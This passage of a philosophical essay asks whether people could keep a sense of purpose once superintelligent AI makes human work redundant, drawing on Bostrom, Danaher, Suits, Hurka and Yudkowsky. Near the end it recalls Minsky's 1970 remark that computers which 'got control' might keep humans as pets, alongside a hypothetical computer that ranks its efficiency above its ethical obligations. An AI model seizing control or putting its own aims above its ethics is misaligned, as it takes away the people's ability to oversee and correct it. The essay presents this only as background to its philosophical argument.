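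In deep redundancy, Gates could skip the gym, because a pill or a swarm of tiny machines would make him fitter while he slept. He wouldn't need to study either if an AI could put new knowledge straight into his brain. He could still go round the shops, but this wouldn't find him a better coat, since an algorithm would already have picked the one he would like most. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom compares such everyday necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together, and asks what would give people's lives a shape without them.

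His most troubling example is raising a child. The Independent quotes his suggestion that, with a perfect machine substitute available, "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by doing some of the parenting yourself. The machine would be better at teaching the child to read and would never lose its temper. A father who sometimes snaps at his daughter would apparently be putting his own wish to be a parent ahead of what is good for her.

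### The argument from deep redundancy

These examples suggest an argument that goes beyond discovery and creative work.

1. In a post-instrumental world, machines could do nearly everything that people do, and do it better.
2. An activity loses its point for a person once something else could do it better.
3. So nearly all human activity would lose its point.
4. A person whose activities have no point has no purpose.
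5. So nearly everyone would live without purpose.

Premise 2 is false as stated, since people happily do many things that others do better, as Amodei does when he cycles up mountains. It becomes more plausible if we restrict it to cases where something better is immediately available for free.

People do abandon many activities under those conditions, including some they partly enjoyed. Lederman describes Sellero, his in-laws' village in the Italian Alps, where people born around 1910 did their laundry in the public fountains. Their grandchildren grew up with washing machines. Hardly anyone would go back, but the older villagers missed the gossip at the fountains. They could still have met there, but the need to wash had brought them together, and the gossip ended with it. *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Arena Magazine's review of Bostrom's book, reports Bostrom's more general point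 that many activities we think of as valuable in themselves turn out to depend heavily on being useful.

The villagers' loss is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it does not show that premise 2 is true. When the washing machines arrived, the villagers lost an occasion to gossip. Gossip still had a point, and they could have made another occasion for it.

Premise 2 also depends on confusing an activity that a machine could do better with one that nobody needs to do. If a pill kept everyone fit, nobody would need to exercise. A woman who still ran in the park each morning would have lost one reason for running, but she would have no new reason to stop, and her slowness would hurt no one. Someone or something still has to give injections, however, and if a machine could do it painlessly, a nurse who insisted on doing it by hand would be causing her patient avoidable pain for the sake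 of her own sense of purpose.

Superior machines therefore give people a reason to stand aside only where somebody else has a stake in the result. People could still do a great deal for its own sake, including games and other projects they set themselves. But this does not help a person whose purpose is to be useful, because being useful requires somebody else to have a stake in the result.

### Acts that only one person can perform

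Some acts matter to another person because of who does them. If a man promises to visit his friend in hospital but sends a robot instead, he has not kept his promise, even if the robot is far better company. Likewise, no other person or machine, however capable, can make his apology for him.

Bostrom gives this idea a general form in the Clearer Thinking interview. Suppose Anna cares about Ben and wants his wishes to come true, and Ben wants Anna herself to do something. Anna then has a purpose she can't hand over to a machine, however capable it is. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds the example of a wedding speech. A couple who asked a friend to speak might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written every word, even if the speech was excellent.

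Traditions can work in the same way. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that no one can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. He also imagines a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. Bostrom thinks there may be many such "quiet" values that people hardly notice now, much as they can't see the stars in daylight.

People could even create needs on purpose, so that others had something to do. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the other has to climb it to spare them the sadness. The climber would probably feel that the need was a pretence. But the needs in most of the examples above aren't invented to keep someone busy. A woman who hopes her husband will remember their anniversary wants him to think of her, and would want this whether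 or not he was short of purpose.

This argument depends on people continuing to want things specifically from one another. Greenberg mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but she told him that not all of her friends share that preference. If people came to prefer machines as confidants, they would have less use for their friends, and a philosophical point about promises would not change that. A friend who was no longer wanted could still care about the other person but would have little to do for them.

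The idea of acts that only one person can perform also applies to parenting. In an interview with the podcaster Johnathan Bi, Bostrom says that continuing an existing relationship has some value, which would be lost if a robot took a parent's place, even if nobody noticed. The child has a relationship with this father, and a better father would not continue it. Lederman adds that much of caring for people is small-scale, unlike curing a deadly disease. The value of helping one another might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

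The word "harming" also depends on an odd comparison between parents and anyone who might do better. We do not usually think that parents harm their children by being less patient than the couple next door, even if the children might be slightly better off with that couple. Parents have to be good enough, and beyond that they may bring up their children in their own way. This standard would rise somewhat if perfect help were free. Parents would be doing something terrible if they refused to let a machine treat their child's pneumonia, but they could still insist on reading bedtime stories themselves.

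A parent who let a machine do the night feeds would lose little. But affection between parents and children grows partly out of chores, and a parent who handed over all of them might become a parent in name only, with no relationship left to continue.

### Hammerton's criticisms

The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book in 2024, found two main reasons in it for optimism about deep redundancy. Life could contain enough pleasure, beauty and engaging challenges to make up for any lack of meaning, and such a life need not lack meaning at all.

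The second reason is a reply to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who argues that a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. People whose effort was entirely redundant could not meet this requirement. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and to love and appreciate what is good, and he develops a theory of meaning that allows for this.

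Hammerton's most important criticism is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one source of value against another. We can't know whether intense experiences of beauty would compensate for a loss of meaning without an account of how much each contributes to a good life. Hammerton also objects that Bostrom presents a theory on which life in utopia could be meaningful without systematically defending it against its rivals, so a reader who already agrees with Metz has little reason to adopt it.

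Both criticisms are fair, though the second matters less if some human effort would not be redundant. A woman who keeps a promise to her dying brother produces something valuable that no machine could have. She could therefore satisfy even Metz's requirement, as Hammerton describes it, though in a smaller way than someone who cures a disease.

Hammerton also complains that Bostrom explains why the subject matters only at the start. Bostrom's reasons are that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases reveal what our values are made of, much as a particle accelerator reveals the constituents of matter. Hammerton expects that, without reminders of this, many readers will consider a world of nanobots and brain editing a low priority. Events since 2024 have made the question less remote for some people. Pure mathematicians already face a version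 of it in their work, though not yet in activities such as exercise, which no pill has replaced.

### The achievement gap

Machines can make people less important at work long before they replace them. The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation can deprive people of achievements even when they keep their jobs. They judge how great an achievement is by four conditions:

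- The result is valuable, or at least not bad. Winning at Go does the world no particular good, but it still reveals a player's excellence.
- The person contributes to the result in a way that isn't mostly luck. A lottery winner has not achieved their wealth.
- The person commits something costly, such as effort, time or years of training. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but has given up far more to run it well.
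- The person acts voluntarily.

None of these four factors is a strict test by itself. Mozart might have written an opera with little effort, and someone forced to run a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something by finishing. Danaher and Nyholm recommend considering all four together.

They argue that automation weakens the first three, but how badly depends on what people are left to do. Those who maintain the machines become like a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but do not perform. Workers who carry out a machine's plans lose the chance to be creative. Supervisors keep the most, but there are few supervising jobs, and even supervisors can lose touch with the result. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not work out its winning moves.

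Danaher and Nyholm's main example of following a machine's orders is the Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route planned by an algorithm. The table compares her with an imagined worker who does the same job without the algorithm.

| Condition | Worker who plans her own route | Worker who follows the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | Delivers the goods and devises an efficient way to collect them | Delivers the goods, but her own share is walking and lifting |
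| Contribution | Her knowledge of the shelves affects how quickly orders leave | The algorithm's plan largely determines the speed |
| Cost | Mental and physical effort | Mostly physical effort |
| Voluntariness | Limited by her need for a wage | Much the same |

One objection is that automation can make work harder in other ways. Uber's software finds passengers and plans the route, but drivers may have to work longer hours to earn a decent wage and worry constantly about their ratings. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra hardship doesn't always make for a greater achievement. If a driver works longer only because the pay has fallen, the extra hours are a sign that the job has got worse.

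They also describe achievement gaps as a counterpart of responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. Scripter (2024) reports in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that Daniel Tigard rejected this comparison while accepting that automation could deprive people of opportunities for achievement. With a responsibility gap, we still feel that someone ought to answer for the harm, but when we learn that a machine produced an excellent result by itself, we stop looking for a person to praise. Tigard seems right about this, but his point is about blame and praise, and the worker has still lost the achievement.

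Scripter's own reply is more damaging. He distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement at work, from a strong version, that it will leave fewer opportunities overall. The weak version is true but not very alarming, because gains elsewhere might make up for the losses. The strong version would be alarming, but Scripter finds no evidence in Danaher and Nyholm's argument that automation removes more opportunities than it creates.

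He describes two ways opportunities could grow. He calls the first achievement spread. Suppose an AI diagnoses cancer better than all but the best specialists. Those specialists lose some of their distinction, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can now save patients who would have died. Because diagnosis was only a means to healing, the rural doctor now achieves more of what medicine is for. The second is an achievement swap, in which automation frees people to do something else worth achieving. When cash machines took over much of the work of handing out banknotes, tellers spent more time advising customers. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced tedious calculation with difficult conceptual work that was more enjoyable.

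Scripter concedes that healing might be too easy to count as an achievement if technology let ordinary people cure any illness by touching the patient with a finger. But he argues that medical AI won't be like this in the near or middle term, because doctors will still have plenty of other difficult things to do.

A superintelligence, however, would closely resemble the healing finger. Achievement spread requires humans to keep doing some demanding part of the job, and an achievement swap requires another task for them to move on to. Deep redundancy removes both. Scripter's argument is therefore convincing for the coming years of ordinary automation, but once machines can do the whole job, the strong version of the thesis becomes hard to deny, at least for paid work.

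He also doubts that the warehouse worker has lost much achievement, since choosing a path between shelves was never much of an achievement, and collecting goods at high speed for hours is still hard. She has lost control over her work. One worker in a study of Amazon's warehouses said that eight hours could feel like 24 because there was no need to think. The scanner that gives directions also lets managers track each worker's pace. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap and warns that a company that mistook it for an achievement gap might respond with prizes and competitions and leave the surveillance in place.

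### Whether service is essential

People also value work because it helps someone, and work can help without being difficult or skilful. A hospital porter who wheels patients to surgery may achieve little by Danaher and Nyholm's standards, but the patients need him.

Lederman traces the fear of losing this to *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that gave the word "robot" its modern use. Domin, who manages the robot factory, promises a world without poverty or the degradation of labour. His engineer, Alquist, answers that there was "something good in service and something great in humility". Karl Marx made a more ambitious claim in his notebooks of 1844. As Lederman explains it, Marx thought that people fully realise their own nature only by producing what others need and so coming to recognise the other person in themselves. If Marx was right, people could not fully realise their nature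 in a world where nobody needed their work.

Danaher takes nearly the opposite view in his book *Automation and Utopia*, from which Lederman quotes: "Work is bad for most people most of the time." Danaher wants human workers to become obsolete sooner. This is consistent with what he and Nyholm wrote about achievement, because work could provide something valuable and still be bad overall. Lederman supports this view with the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him time for himself. Luo cycled to Tibet and back, read philosophy, and in 2021 wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that resonated with overworked young people across China.

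Luo's story is good evidence that many jobs are bad, but weaker evidence about being needed. He wanted a job that left him time, and he might have welcomed useful work that did. People who hate their jobs usually complain about the hours, the pay or the boss, and rarely about being useful to customers. Danaher's case therefore gives us a reason to welcome the end of employment as most people know it, but it doesn't settle whether Alquist was right about service.

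Lederman agrees with Alquist that service is good in itself, so its end would be a loss. But he doesn't think it would be a loss on balance, because love of family and friends, and new works of art, could more than make up for it. He admits he is drawn to the gloomier view, but concludes that it is narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering "just because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

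This is a good reply to anyone who wants the suffering to continue. A doctor who hoped malaria would survive so she could keep treating it would have her priorities wrong. But a doctor could be delighted by a cure and still miss her work. Similarly, no good parent wants a child to stay helpless, yet many feel a loss when their children stop needing them, and we do not call them narcissists.

Lederman accepts this too. He compares his own feelings with, among other things, the decline of the dialects around Sellero, which had separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and the porridge made from chestnut flour. The dialects came from a life in which meals were uncertain. Even the old people do not wish to return to that life, but they can reasonably grieve for what was lost with it. His charge of narcissism therefore applies only to people who think the world would be worse overall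 without need.

This criticism may not be fair even to all of them. Marx's concern, as Lederman describes it, was for everyone's development, and people who receive help also have an interest in being able to give it. A disabled man may resent depending on others mainly because they never let him do anything for them in return. Someone who regrets, for his sake, that people will no longer need each other's help is not thinking about their own chance to be a hero.

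The case for keeping needs gets weaker, though, as the needs get more serious. Nobody should have to suffer a stroke so that a nurse has a vocation, but many people would happily put up with a badly made bookshelf if a friend had built it. Lederman defines service as work that meets people's significant needs and wants, so it could partly survive in a world without serious need, as long as people still wanted things from each other. It would survive mainly among people who knew one another, and the porter's service to strangers would be gone.

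### What people without needed work are like

Many people already live without doing work that others need, and the evidence about them is mixed. Unemployment is clearly bad for people. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of people in work. Studies that followed people over time suggested that unemployment caused some of this distress. The harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, so lack of money probably explains part of it.

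Losing work can also make people less curious. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, yet loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931. The villagers were also poor and frightened about the future, which a friendly AI would presumably prevent, but their example still counts against the idea that free time by itself leads people to learn.

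Retired people generally do much better. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) found from survey data on about 8,000 older Americans that retirement increased their sense of purpose. The increase came mainly from poorer people who had left jobs they disliked, as Danaher would expect. One reader of Lederman's essay, retired for more than four years, wrote that he filled his days with films, books and video games. He did not look for meaning in his life and was happy without it.

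*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they had not been working before and their days can hardly have changed much. The paper's explanation is that society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. Similarly, *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain felt better when more of the people around them were also out of work.

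These findings suggest that the figures for unemployment exaggerate how bad universal redundancy would be. If nobody had a job, being without one would not mean failing to meet other people's expectations. The figures for retirement may be too encouraging, though. Most pensioners can look back on decades of useful work and feel that they have earned a rest. Many also look after grandchildren or volunteer, so other people still need them. Later generations might have no useful work to look back on and nobody who needs them.

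The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests other guides to the future, including aristocrats and bohemians, who enjoy the arts, and monks and nuns, who live largely within themselves. All of them have found ways to fill their lives without an ordinary job. But aristocrats had estates to run and a rank that other people recognised, and monks believe that their prayers matter to God. People in all these groups also chose or inherited an unusual way of life, while everyone would have to live in a post-instrumental world, including people with no taste for art or contemplation.

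All of this evidence concerns shallow redundancy, since a pensioner still has to cook, exercise and keep in touch with her friends. Residents of nursing homes, for whom staff do nearly everything, come somewhat closer to deep redundancy. Langer and Rodin (1976) told residents on one floor of a home in Connecticut that they were responsible for their own lives, and offered each a plant to look after. They told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and gave them plants that the nurses would water. Three weeks later, 93% of the residents with more responsibility had improved overall, compared with 21% of the others. Over the following 18 months, 15% of the residents with more responsibility died, compared with 30% of the others.

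The experiment included only 91 people, and the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. The residents with more responsibility also had more choice about how to spend their time, so the benefit may have come from control rather than from having a plant that depended on them. Either way, they seem to have gained from looking after something the nurses could easily have looked after for them.

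## Games and chosen projects as a source of purpose

The nursing-home residents who watered their own plants did a job that the nurses would otherwise have done. The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits thought that in an ideal world almost everything worth doing would be like that. In *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), he defends the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work and has nothing to eat when winter comes. Suits's grasshopper accepts that he will starve, but insists that his way of life would be right in a world without winters, which a friendly AI could presumably provide.

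### What counts as a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of a concept that nobody could define. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, divide his full definition into three parts:

- The player aims at a goal that people could describe, and reach, without the game. Suits calls it the prelusory goal, from the Latin for play. In golf, it is that a ball should end up in a hole.
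- Constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- The player accepts the rules willingly, because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game.

Suits remarks, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), that outside games people would consider it irrational to put needless obstacles in their own way. The definition still covers much more than sport.

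| Activity | Goal | Easier means that the rules forbid | Reason for accepting the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | A ball in a hole | Carrying it there | Without them there would be no golf |
| Skiing to the South Pole today | Standing at the Pole | Flying there | The traveller wants to ski there |
| Proving a theorem that an AI has already proved | Having a correct proof | Asking the AI | The mathematician wants to find the proof unaided |

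Lederman, who prefers the name "artificial projects", includes Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions among them. These fit the definition poorly because both men were using the best means they had. Nobody could fly to the Pole in 1911, and Scott took motorised sledges. Lederman's other example, people who now fly to Antarctica to ski only the last degree of latitude (about 111 kilometres), fits much better. Skiing to the Pole became a game once there was an easier way to get there, although the skiing itself hardly changed. A superintelligence would likewise turn most of what people now do for a living into games, provided they went on doing it by choice.

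Doing mathematics alongside a superintelligence could be a game for some people and an ordinary form of learning for others, depending on what they want. If a mathematician wants a proof, refusing to ask the AI for it creates a needless obstacle, so she is playing a game. But if she wants to understand the theorem, and only really understands what she has worked out herself, then working it out is her most efficient way to understand it, and she is studying.

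### Suits's utopia and its collapse

In Suits's utopia, as the New Statesman (2019) describes it, people can instantly have anything they want, from a beautiful house to complete scientific understanding. One inhabitant builds houses by carpentry anyway, because it takes more skill than ordering them by telepathy. Suits argues that people with no needs would have nothing to do but play games, and that game-playing is therefore the ideal of existence.

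According to *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021), Suits reaches this conclusion by arguing that art, love and friendship would disappear too, since they depend on some kind of scarcity. This is hard to believe of friendship. Two people who lack nothing could still enjoy talking to each other, and a conversation is not usually an attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Hurka also rejects the claim that games are the supreme good, and argues only that they are one good among others.

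Erspamer and Ridge also find a contradiction in the book. Suits defined efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource. He did this to explain why a man who chooses the long way home isn't playing a game, even though he seems to forbid himself the quicker route. Suits argued that if the man's time is not limited, the longer walk is not inefficient. But nothing is limited in Suits's utopia, so no rule could make anyone inefficient, and nobody could play a game.

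Suits later called games "scarcity generators", because a card game restricts players to 52 cards in a world with plenty of cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this does not help, because utopia still has unlimited means of getting a ball into a hole. They add that the rules cannot forbid a quicker way of *winning*, since someone who breaks the rules has not won. Drawing on a later proposal of Hurka's, they suggest that players accept the rules because the rules make the activity difficult. A hole-in-one would be difficult even in utopia. This revision seems to work, so the contradiction comes from Suits's wording and does little to undermine his picture of how people might live.

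Suits himself had a more serious doubt. Near the end of the book, the grasshopper imagines utopia's downfall. Its carpenters and scientists decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than computer-built ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they ban the computers and forget that they were ever playing. The grasshopper also has a recurring dream in which everyone is playing a game without knowing it, and each person he tells ceases to exist. An article in Research Outreach (2020) on Deborah Vossen's work on Suits describes him as leaving people a choice between delusion and oblivion.

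Suits's prediction is about psychology, and chess is some evidence against it. Chess players know that a phone can beat them, and they have neither banned phones nor convinced themselves that the world needs their moves. But they never thought their moves were needed. Carpenters and scientists are used to being needed, so the prediction is more plausible for them, or at least for the first generation.

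### Why a game might be worth playing

Hurka's defence of games starts from the claim that difficult activities are good in themselves. Tying a shoelace is not usually an achievement, and starting a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. He thinks difficulty explains most of these differences.

He illustrates the idea with a model. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose someone reaches a main goal through two intermediate goals, each of which required two smaller ones. The main goal is worth 7, the intermediate goals 3 each, and the four smaller ones 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. A good game requires this kind of structure. A golfer, for example, has to drive the ball a long way, place it accurately, escape from bunkers and putt, all for one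 score.

The model doesn't require the main goal to matter, which is why it suits games. Hurka also holds that it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good, as someone who plays for love of the game does by valuing its difficulty.

An elaborate enough way of boiling an egg could score very well on this model, which suggests that complexity isn't enough. John Tasioulas, who wrote the second half of the paper, argues that the main good in games is play itself rather than achievement. *Games and the Good Life* takes a position between the two, arguing that each is partly right. A superintelligence threatens neither achievement nor play, since golf would be as hard as before and people could still play it for fun.

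Playing a game well need not be trivial, even when the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. Hurka concedes, however, that if two activities are equally difficult and one of them frees a nation from oppression, that one is the better achievement, so we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. People in utopia could go through the procedures of farming or medicine, but they would not really be feeding or curing anyone. Hurka thinks such a world might still be better than ours on balance, and it is hard to disagree, since nobody in it would be hungry or ill.

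### Danaher's retreat and Bostrom's five defences

Danaher wants paid work to end, but the machines that free people from bad jobs will also take over science and the relief of suffering, which are among the best things people do. He had once hoped that people could keep up by merging with machines. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) calls that plan uncertain and adds that it might drag people back into the world of work if it succeeded. He therefore recommends that people leave the great practical tasks to machines and withdraw into a life of family, friends and games.

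His best argument is that master furniture-makers and chess players flourish through devotion to doing something well. The need to make money often forces people to cut corners, and without that pressure they could do the work properly. The argument is sound but incomplete, because customers also help craftspeople maintain their standards. A chair-maker learns about a chair's flaws when a buyer complains of backache. Makers in a post-instrumental world would need demanding friends or rivals to provide that criticism.

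Danaher also draws on Hannah Arendt, who ranked acting freely and spontaneously among other people above the labour of staying alive. He defends idleness as a way of living by one's own choices. He accepts that games are trivial, in that they serve no larger purpose, but argues that they are still real because players acquire real skills, make real friends and feel real disappointment. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) develops the proposal into a "Virtual Utopia", in which people retreat to worlds that technology creates and sustains. The Dublin Review of Books quotes his claim that history "bends towards the utopia of games".

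Bostrom gives games a smaller role. The Independent reports that he has "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which future technology could make far more intense. The second is richness of experience, such as a deeper appreciation of natural beauty or quantum physics. The third is activities that people do for their own sake, and the fourth is artificial purposes, such as climbing Everest. The fifth is what he calls sociocultural entanglement, which includes caring for someone or making them a present by hand.

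The first two rings require no effort, so they would make life enjoyable without giving it a purpose. Pleasure still matters as a minimum. Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten review that everyone in such a world could be at least blissfully happy, so the worry about purpose concerns what people would lack despite feeling wonderful. Artificial purposes give people something to aim at, and Bostrom suggests that an AI could design challenges to suit them. The social ring is the strongest because it can give people reasons they did not simply invent.

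### Purposes that one can drop

A man who decides to climb Everest can decide the next morning not to bother. If nothing counts against changing his mind, he probably had a whim rather than a purpose. A doctor, by contrast, can't stop in the middle of an operation just because she has lost interest.

A purpose can be real even if the person is free to drop it. A novelist may give up writing and a nun may leave her convent, and nobody concludes that they never had a purpose. The important question is whether they had a reason to continue. Someone who has practised a Bach fugue for six months has such a reason, since stopping now would waste most of the effort. But this reason is fairly weak, and it doesn't yet exist on the first day of practice.

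Other people can supply stronger purposes, such as a promise to keep, or what Arena Magazine, reviewing Bostrom's book, calls the "gift of purpose" from a friend. This also happens in games. A goalkeeper who walks off at half-time lets down ten teammates, even though the result doesn't matter to the world. Alexander similarly suggests that playing in a competition the whole community cares about, such as the World Cup, is a natural way to make a difference to others. A purpose that began as an arbitrary choice can thus become one that a person isn't free to drop without letting someone down, though this doesn't happen with a solitary crossword.

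### Challenges when something stronger is watching

If a climber falls into a crevasse and a friendly AI lifts her out unharmed, it may seem that she was never really climbing. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended and no rescue will come. Alexander finds this the most appealing idea in Bostrom's book, but asks what should happen to someone who lies dying in such a zone and shouts that they regret their choice. Climbers might agree beforehand on a safe word that would call the AI back. Alexander says it is a tough question whether the law should let people enter without one.

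Most challenges don't need such zones, because an AI can remove the danger and still let people fail. A climber it rescues has not reached the summit, and if it carried her there, she would not have climbed the mountain. On Hurka's model, someone who achieves the six lesser goals but misses the main one gets 10 instead of 17. People whom an AI protected from every fall would therefore still have something to lose, though this protection would be a serious loss for anyone who thinks that risking death is the point of mountaineering.

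Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed these problems in a series of essays on what he called fun theory, written mostly in late 2008 and early 2009. In *High Challenge*, he argues that making life ever easier would be as much of a mistake as making a video game ever easier, and that the aim should be to replace drudgery with better challenges. But in *Emotional Involvement*, he objects that a life of video games would be a series of episodes with no lasting consequences, and that people would care less about them than about much smaller events in their real lives. This is a good objection to games that reset after each session, but it applies less to a garden that someone has tended for thirty years or a rivalry between two villages.

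Yudkowsky also thought that a stronger mind could spoil a challenge merely by being available. In *Harmful Options*, he suggests that a video game would be less fun if an easier route were always in view, even for players who never took it, because resisting temptation takes effort. Chess tournaments avoid this problem by banning engines and enforcing the ban. A person working alone on a theorem would have to resist asking the AI for the answer every time she got stuck. She could ask the AI in advance not to tell her for a year, even if she begged, and a well-disposed AI might agree.

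In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses Iain M. Banks's novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a civilisation of great abundance. He complains that the human characters are hangers-on while the Minds do everything that matters. He proposes that superintelligences should stay out of human pursuits, or that people should have different emotions that let them live happily while outclassed. The first proposal would work for sport, where people can decide who competes. It is much less attractive in medicine, because people would die if the best doctor were excluded. So it protects the challenges that matter least to others, and most of those are games.

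Alexander has a different doubt about sport. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they could lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense and would mainly reward whoever missed the fewest training sessions. This might well ruin weightlifting for spectators, but it would matter less to most amateurs, who already know roughly how they will do. For example, a runner may expect to finish a marathon in about four and a half hours, but still has to run the distance to do it.

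### Who could live this way

A reader of Lederman's essay called the proposal sheltered. He wrote that academics might find enough meaning in self-chosen projects, but that most people find real meaning only in objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may be unusually bad at finding meaning this way, because they love their jobs and depend on them for value, while plenty of other people get a great deal from their hobbies.

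Lederman is right that an appetite for pastimes has little to do with education. Danaher similarly points to amateur athletes and hobbyists who turn up every week because they love what they do. But nearly all of these people also have jobs, families to support or other serious commitments, and they may enjoy their hobbies partly as a rest from something else. Danaher also cites basic-income experiments, in which people who received money unconditionally did not become idle. They mostly spent it improving their own and their families' lives. This is encouraging, but people in a post-instrumental world would have no practical improvements left to make.

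Some people might not need projects at all. A review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Bayesian Investor criticizes Bostrom for focusing mainly on people like himself, academics in rich Western societies, and barely mentioning that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The people who would suffer most are probably those who want to be useful and don't enjoy contests or contemplation. Research Outreach calls them the "ants", after the fable, and reports that they would reject a life of games as not worth living. Since even difficult games would not help them, they would have to find purpose in what friends and relatives want from them in particular.

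### Making oneself

Lederman thinks people would also have one purpose that isn't artificial, the task of becoming themselves, which no machine can take over. He compares this task to making a work of art out of one's patience, humour, rage, hobbies and tastes. In one sense he is plainly right, because a machine can't become patient for someone.

A superior AI could advise people on what kind of person to become. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to become more cautious. An AI that has known her all her life can tell how she would turn out either way, and which person she would be gladder to have become. It has never been wrong, and she can't understand its reasons. If she always takes its advice, she still does the work of changing, but she is like a builder following someone else's drawings. Mill would say that she was letting something else choose her plan of life.

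If a person refuses an AI's advice on improving her character so that the result will be her own doing, she seems to be playing a game in Suits's sense. Her goal is a good character, and she forbids herself the most efficient means, which is to ask the AI. Shaping her own character would then be one more artificial project.

Lederman could answer that a good character was never her whole goal. If she wants a character that she has chosen, she cannot get it by letting something else choose, so she is not giving up a more efficient means. This is a good answer, but it has limits. A man with a violent temper would wrong his family if he turned down sound advice so that his recovery would be all his own work.

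The AI's advice may also settle less than the example assumes. A witty, impatient person and a slow, gentle one can be equally admirable, and even an adviser that knew everything might have to report that neither was better. The person in the example would then have to choose for herself. Nobody knows how often people face such choices, but if they are common, Lederman's task would remain even for people who took all the good advice they could get.

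Another difficulty, raised by the same reader, is that people form their characters by facing real challenges. Lederman answered that rock climbing and reading novels are part of who he is, though he is not particularly good at climbing and will never write a novel. Hobbies can shape a person's tastes and teach patience and good humour in defeat. But Hurka cites the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. It would also lack the courage of someone who hides a refugee and the generosity of someone who shares their last loaf. People could still become many kinds of person, but not some of the kinds they now admire most.

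## Freedom under a well-meaning superior AI

Someone living under a friendly AI might keep her games, her friends and the task of shaping her own character, but only because the AI let her. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known description of that position in *Life* magazine in November 1970. He said that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The article, Darrach's (1970) *Shaky, the first electronic person*, was about a robot in California that could push a ramp up to a platform, roll up it and knock off a block. Minsky predicted in the article that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive within three to eight years.

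Minsky may not have meant this very seriously. The science writer John Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that before a 1993 interview, one of Minsky's former associates warned him to ask Minsky if he meant what he said and not to use anything Minsky hadn't said three times. The remark was also about an AI that had gone wrong. The article it appeared in had just described a hypothetical computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defences and came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Life as a pet was the best that people could hope for after that. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that living as a pet would be bad even if nothing had gone wrong and the owner were kind.

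### Freedom as having no master

On one common view, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty. A dog whose owner leaves every door open has a lot of it, and people would keep all of theirs under a superintelligence that never interfered with them.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, defends a different view, known as republicanism after the Roman republic. The Romans thought a slave was unfree because he depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master, however much the master let him do. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about politics. At election time the boss may let her say what she likes, but Pettit does not count this as freedom, because she speaks with his permission.

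In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which Sparrow quotes, Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

Pettit defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty), deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening any of these. Power is arbitrary, in his sense, if its holder can choose whether to use it and nothing forces the holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. Pettit now uses "unchecked" to explain the term. A wise and generous ruler can therefore have arbitrary power, since "arbitrary" here does not mean capricious or unjust.

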